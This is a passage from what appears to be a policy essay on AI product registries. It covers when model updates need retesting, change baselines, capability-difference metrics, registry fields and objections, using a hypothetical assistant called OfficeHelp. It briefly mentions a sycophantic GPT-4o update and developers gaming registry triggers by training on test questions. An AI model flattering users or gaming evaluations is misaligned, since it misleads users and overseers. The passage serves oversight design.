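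Distinguishing a revision from an extension requires a way to decide whether old test results still cover the changed product. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a useful method from aviation in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. If nothing has changed, the tool stays qualified. If only its surroundings have changed, it stays qualified if the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant analyses the effects and renews the affected parts of the qualification. The need for new work depends on whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the certification goals, so a tiny edit can require new work and a large one may not.

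This distinction also fits an AI registry without changes, and the registry should adopt the same burden of proof. Under DO-330, the old evidence lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds. OfficeHelp's maker would have to rerun a few tests before calling its new prompt a revision, instead of waiting for an official to object. Zietsman would apply the same principle to system prompts and other written instructions for AI agents, which would have to state when they expire and who must review them. The proposal also promotes Zietsman's own framework, PromptQ, but a registry can use the aviation rule without it.

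An AI registry could use an identifier tied to the approved configuration, but the practice would need adapting. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the regulator would need attested hardware or outside tests to trust the identifier. The identifier also has to cover more than code. A registry could hash the weights, system prompt, tool list and settings together, but correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would change that hash completely. The registry would therefore need an exact hash for each configuration and, as in cars, a separate approval number that changes only when the product has to be retested.

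An AI registry can also adapt component lists. It should use them to decide when to retest a system and to find other products with the same model, but not as evidence of what a system can do.

Advance approval has the strictest requirements of these practices, because the maker must be able to describe the change and the regulator must know which results would make it acceptable. Both are possible for OfficeHelp's filter, which either blocks a request or lets it through. For the assistant as a whole, advance approval can work only for routine changes and only for the abilities that the tests cover. Regulators shouldn't use it for new tools, a replacement model or any other change meant to let the product do new kinds of work.

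### Why general-purpose products are the hardest case

The limits in a medical device's change plan depend on its intended use. General-purpose AI models don't have an intended purpose, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the European Commission's research service. CERRE also finds that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. For example, OfficeHelp's maker might test it on spreadsheets, email and hacking, and a customer might then use it to plan chemistry experiments.

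Nobody can reliably predict the effect of further training either. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether a developer could work out in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour, and assess that whole range before release. They knew of no technique for this and doubted that one would appear soon, because in deep learning the result depends on data the model hasn't yet seen. A change plan for OfficeHelp can't guarantee that retraining will be harmless, but it can require the maker to test each new version and hold back any that fail.

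The study's main proposal is to measure the change afterwards. Testers would score the original and altered models on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + … + |Cₙ − Cₙ′|

where C₁ is the original model's level on the first ability, C₁′ is the altered model's level, and n is the number of abilities. If d passed a threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers, the altered model could count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a simple sum because it adds up over a series of updates. If two updates each raise the same ability by five points, d is five after one and ten after both.

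A sum is less suitable for detecting a dangerous skill, because a model that gains three points in each of four abilities has the same d, 12, as one that gains 12 points in a single ability. The largest single difference, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider but don't choose as their measure, would be three for the first model and 12 for the second. They also say their method isn't meant to detect a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks, and hacking could easily be one of those. A registry should therefore set a separate limit for each dangerous ability, whether or not it also uses the total.

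It would also have to test the whole deployed configuration. The study treats prompts, scaffolding and tools as parts of the system around the model, so by its measure OfficeHelp's model didn't change in April, when the score on the hacking exercises nearly doubled.

Experiments might eventually make advance limits more practical. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest applying one common method, such as compressing the weights, at several strengths to several models and measuring how much each model's abilities change. If the strength predicted the change well, a regulator could, for example, let companies store weights with 8 bits each without new tests but require tests at 4 bits. The regulator would need such a study for every popular method, and a new method would have no limits until someone had studied it.

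### Ten small updates

Suppose a registry requires a new report when a score changes by at least three points. OfficeHelp completes 60% of the office tasks at approval, and each of ten updates adds two points. If each update is compared only with the version before it, the maker never has to file a new report. The product ends the year at 80%, but its registry entry still lists 60%.

If the maker compares each update with the approved baseline, the second update is four points above it and triggers a report. The authority checks the product and makes 64% the new baseline. The fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth updates trigger reports in the same way, so the authority gets five reports instead of none, and the entry is never more than two points out of date.

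The FDA's rule for medical devices has the same kind of fixed baseline. Manufacturers should assess the combined effect of all changes since the last clearance, according to *Time for a Reboot* (2016), a summary of the draft guidance by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

Small losses also add up, which statisticians call "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where each drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before and still pass as "not much worse". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated policies for approving updates to medical AI. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and didn't worsen any other by more than a set margin. One policy compared each update with the version currently in use. With a two-point margin, a manufacturer could give up two points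 of specificity for a slight gain in sensitivity in every update, losing 20 points of specificity over ten updates.

Another policy compared every update with the first approved version. This limits the total loss, but if a device has improved from 80% to 90%, later updates can bring it back down to nearly 80%. In the simulations, gradual decline occurred regularly under policies that didn't control the rate of wrong approvals. A registry should therefore compare each update with both the approved baseline and the current version, as the FDA recommends for change plans.

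Errors from repeated testing also build up. Feng and colleagues designed policies that control them over a whole series of updates, but assumed that the patients and data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of data that change over time. OfficeHelp's users would change too, for instance if a large hospital signed up in August.

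The three-point trigger also needs a large enough test. With the 200 paired tasks in the earlier example, the margin was about five points, so chance alone could easily set it off. About 600 tasks would reduce the margin to three points.

Some products can be re-evaluated after an update with less human checking. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) compares the old and new versions on the same real requests. Where both give the same answer, the update can't have made the result better or worse. If they disagree on 1% of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point, and nobody has to check any answers. If they disagree more often, people need to check only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human checking. When checking was necessary, it typically took 327 answers, compared with 2,906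 for ordinary random checking. The method can also spread one allowance for error over an unlimited series of updates.

The method requires answers that are simply right or wrong, so it doesn't cover open-ended chat. It could work for OfficeHelp's filter, but the regulator would have to set a separate limit for harmful requests, which the method allows. Otherwise, if only 0.5% of requests are harmful, a new filter could let all of them through and still agree with the old filter on 99.5% of traffic.

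### What an entry could contain

OfficeHelp's entry might look like this in April, after the maker has added web browsing and code execution. Nearly every field has a precedent in an existing rule or guidance document.

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approval number | OH-02 | The vehicle software identifier (RXSWIN) |
| Exact configuration | Hashes of the system prompt, tool list and settings; model "larch-2-latest", hash withheld by supplier | The hash field in CISA's minimum elements, extended to files that aren't code |
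| Test conditions | 15 April 2027; 50 million tokens per hacking exercise; filter off; standard scaffold | The EU code's Model Report |
| Scores with error | Office tasks: 62% ± 3.9 points (600 tasks). Hacking exercises: 38% ± 6.7 points (200 tasks) | The confidence intervals in FDA change plans |
| Valid until | 15 October 2027, or earlier if the maker adds a tool, replaces the model or exceeds the tested inference budget | The EU code's six-month updates and its list of conditions that would undermine the safety case |
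| Change history | February: reworded prompt, quick retest. April: web browsing and code execution, full retest | The Model Report's changelog and the FDA's rule on earlier changes |
| Known derivatives | A version for law firms and a version for schools | The G7's lineage field, searched in reverse |

The expiry conditions would be the most useful addition for buyers. If the maker has doubled the inference budget since April, a hospital could see that the scores no longer apply, even if nobody has retested the product. Zietsman argues that AI documents today are implicitly valid forever. The EU code's Model Report is a partial exception because it lists such conditions, but buyers may never see them.

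The change history should include updates that the maker considered minor. The FDA asks manufacturers to list earlier changes in a new application because the list gives it "a more complete understanding of the device under review", as quoted in *Regulatory Perspectives*, an article in the medical device trade magazine MPO. For AI, a record of minor updates would also let an investigator find the one after which a problem began.

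The list of a model's derivatives is the hardest field to fill. Under the G7's guidance, the maker of a modified model should name the models it came from, but nothing requires the original developer to find out who has modified its work. The registry would have to build the list by searching for other entries that name the model as a parent. This would miss unregistered derivatives, so an empty field would mean only that nobody had reported any.

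### Which updates deserve a full assessment?

The Future Society, whose study of changelogs found that many routine updates could raise systemic risk, proposes three levels of scrutiny in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*:

- Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to a new platform should trigger a comprehensive risk assessment.
- Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could have a simplified assessment or none.
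- Regulators should encourage updates that improve safety.

OfficeHelp's web browser and code tool clearly belong in the top tier. The tenfold inference budget probably does too, since the proposal's example of expanded capability is a longer maximum output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The loosened filter has no obvious place, because the tiers cover updates that strengthen safety but not those that weaken it. The article suggests elsewhere that an update shouldn't need a completely new assessment if it neither adds capability nor weakens safety features, so the filter should presumably be examined.

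Sorting updates by type also depends on someone knowing what an update does before testing it. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could easily have passed as a minor improvement. The Future Society acknowledges that defining and measuring changes correctly is the hard part. A registry could assign each update a provisional tier based on the maker's description, then run a short, fixed set of tests. If the scores changed, the registry would raise the update by a tier, regardless of how the release notes described it.

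The Future Society also recommends clear thresholds for new assessments, public and standardised documentation of every model change, and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour. Under the registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues, a developer would make a complete new submission when a version exceeds the most capable one in its family by 20% in size, training compute or training data. A similar rise on a test of a dangerous ability, or crossing a set score, would also require a new submission, though the team considered such tests unreliable in 2024. A model deployed more than two years after the family's first registration would have to be registered in a new family.

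Measures of size would miss all five of OfficeHelp's changes. Even the fine-tuning adds only 2% to the training compute, so a test of hacking ability would have to catch the April update. The 20% rule can also miss growth that happens in small steps. If each version is 19% larger than the one before it, none triggers a complete submission, yet after four versions the model has doubled in size (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0). The proposal's twice-yearly updates would eventually record the growth, but comparing each new version with the last complete submission would catch it sooner.

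Percentage thresholds are also a problem for test scores. If the threshold is a 20% relative increase, a model that scores 90% would have to reach an impossible 108% to trigger a new submission. A registry should use percentage points and replace a test once the leading models have nearly solved it.

*Update Opacity* (2026) argues that the concepts in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be useful for other systems too, though companies that sell those other systems might object that such rules belong to medicine and cars. For OfficeHelp, the most useful concept would be an assessed baseline, which the Act doesn't currently require for a general office product.

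### Objections

Makers of AI products update them far more often than carmakers update steering software, so frequent reports could be a heavy burden. McKernon and colleagues rejected the unconditional quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, because such reports would put constant pressure on laboratories and probably reveal little more than twice-yearly ones.

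Most updates, however, would need only a log entry and a cheap test. Running 600 short office tasks at 20,000 tokens each uses 12 million tokens, which costs $36 at $3 per million. Testing dangerous abilities properly is much more expensive. At the same token price, 200 long hacking exercises cost about $30,000. A maker could run the cheap tests every week and the expensive ones twice a year, as well as after adding a tool or getting a surprising result from a cheap test. The cost would still burden small companies more than large ones, so a registry could reasonably pay for some of their tests or exempt products that few people use.

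Delay is a stronger objection when an update makes a product safer. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, a manufacturer probably needs a new clearance if it changes a device to significantly reduce a known risk. Copying that rule could leave OfficeHelp's users exposed to a known attack while an official reviewed the fix. The FDA's exception for pure cybersecurity fixes avoids this delay. According to the National Law Review, the manufacturer only has to document its reasons.

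An AI registry could go further and let any urgent safety fix take effect at once, with the maker filing a notice within a few days and test results later. The registry should still require those results, because a fix can have side effects, as Anthropic's stricter classifier for Fable 5 did. The exception also needs to be narrow, or a maker could add a new tool to the same update and label the whole update a safety fix.

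Developers also worry that a registry would expose trade secrets. A system prompt may represent months of work, and McKernon and colleagues warn that details of training methods could help careless or malicious developers as well as competitors. Hashes can show that a prompt has changed without revealing its text. They can't show whether the change matters, so the regulator would sometimes need to read the prompt or test the product. Sensitive details could go into a confidential part of the entry. According to the Commission's guidelines, republished by PPC Land (2025), the AI Act already separates what downstream companies receive from what authorities can request. The test conditions, scores and expiry date should be public, because a buyer can't use the entry without them.

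Companies can also try to avoid any fixed trigger. A developer could keep each update just below the limit, train its model on the registry's test questions, or put all its models into one family to reduce its reporting. McKernon and colleagues would discourage this grouping by holding every model in a family to the requirements for its most capable member. A small translation model would then need the same security as the developer's best hacking model, which would give the developer a reason to register the translation model separately. Comparing each update with a fixed baseline catches small changes as they add up, and secret test questions and random checks make the other tactics riskier.

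Companies may also update products for reasons unrelated to quality. Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have changed products to extend patents, sell supposedly new products and make comparisons harder for competitors. An AI company could similarly make its own record harder to compare by renaming its product every two months. The registry should link each new name to the old entry unless the developer can show that the product is really different.

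The hardest objection to answer is that a registry can give false assurance. A buyer who sees an official number, a hash and an expiry date may assume that a regulator has found the product safe, when the maker may have run all the tests itself. Zietsman explains that aviation certification distinguishes evidence that exists from evidence that is sufficient for the claim. An AI entry could do the same by listing who ran each test and which abilities nobody tested. Some buyers will ignore these details. A current entry with visible gaps is still safer for them than an old one that shows no gaps, but a registry that can't afford to check its entries would do better to publish fewer scores.

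### Models that keep learning

All these practices assume that a product stays the same for some time. That assumption would fail for a general-purpose model that learned from each user after release. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory that slowly gains dangerous knowledge through ordinary work. Some narrower products already change often. The coding company Cursor, for example, updates its Tab model several times a day.

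A registry should first check whether use changes the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a chatbot which remembers a user's preferences may only be adding text to the model's input. In that case the weights stay the same, and the registry can record the memory feature as part of the deployed configuration. If the weights do change, a hash of the model might be out of date within a day.

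The entry would then have to describe the learning process. It could list the starting weights, the parts of the model that can change, the data it learns from, the limits on its abilities, and how the developer returns a copy to an earlier state. The AI Act's exception for high-risk systems that keep learning is similar in requiring the provider to determine the changes in advance. The doubts about predicting the effects of fine-tuning also apply to general-purpose models that keep learning, so the stated limits would be of little use unless someone kept testing the copies.

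Nobody could test every copy, but a developer that hosts them could test a random sample. If it tests 300 of 10,000 copies and none exceeds the limit for hacking, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all copies do. Almost 100 copies could still exceed the limit, so the developer should also test copies whose users work in risky fields, and any copy whose behaviour changes suddenly. It would need to keep dated snapshots as well, so that an investigator could examine a copy as it was on the day of an incident.

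A sampled copy that has learned from a law firm's files may reveal them to the tester, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could threaten privacy. The developer may also have no access to copies that run on users' own computers. As an alternative, Wilf-Townsend suggests regulating how developers let their models change. For example, a developer could allow a copy to learn a customer's writing style but block changes to its safeguards, if someone finds a reliable way to separate the two.

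Responsibility would be harder to assign too. In another of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer makes a model that doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent didn't intend the change and probably couldn't have detected it, while the developer could have detected it but may never have seen that copy. A registry could reasonably make whoever hosts the copies responsible for sampling them and correcting the entry, since the host can at least run the tests. The agent would then be responsible for a copy on their own laptop.
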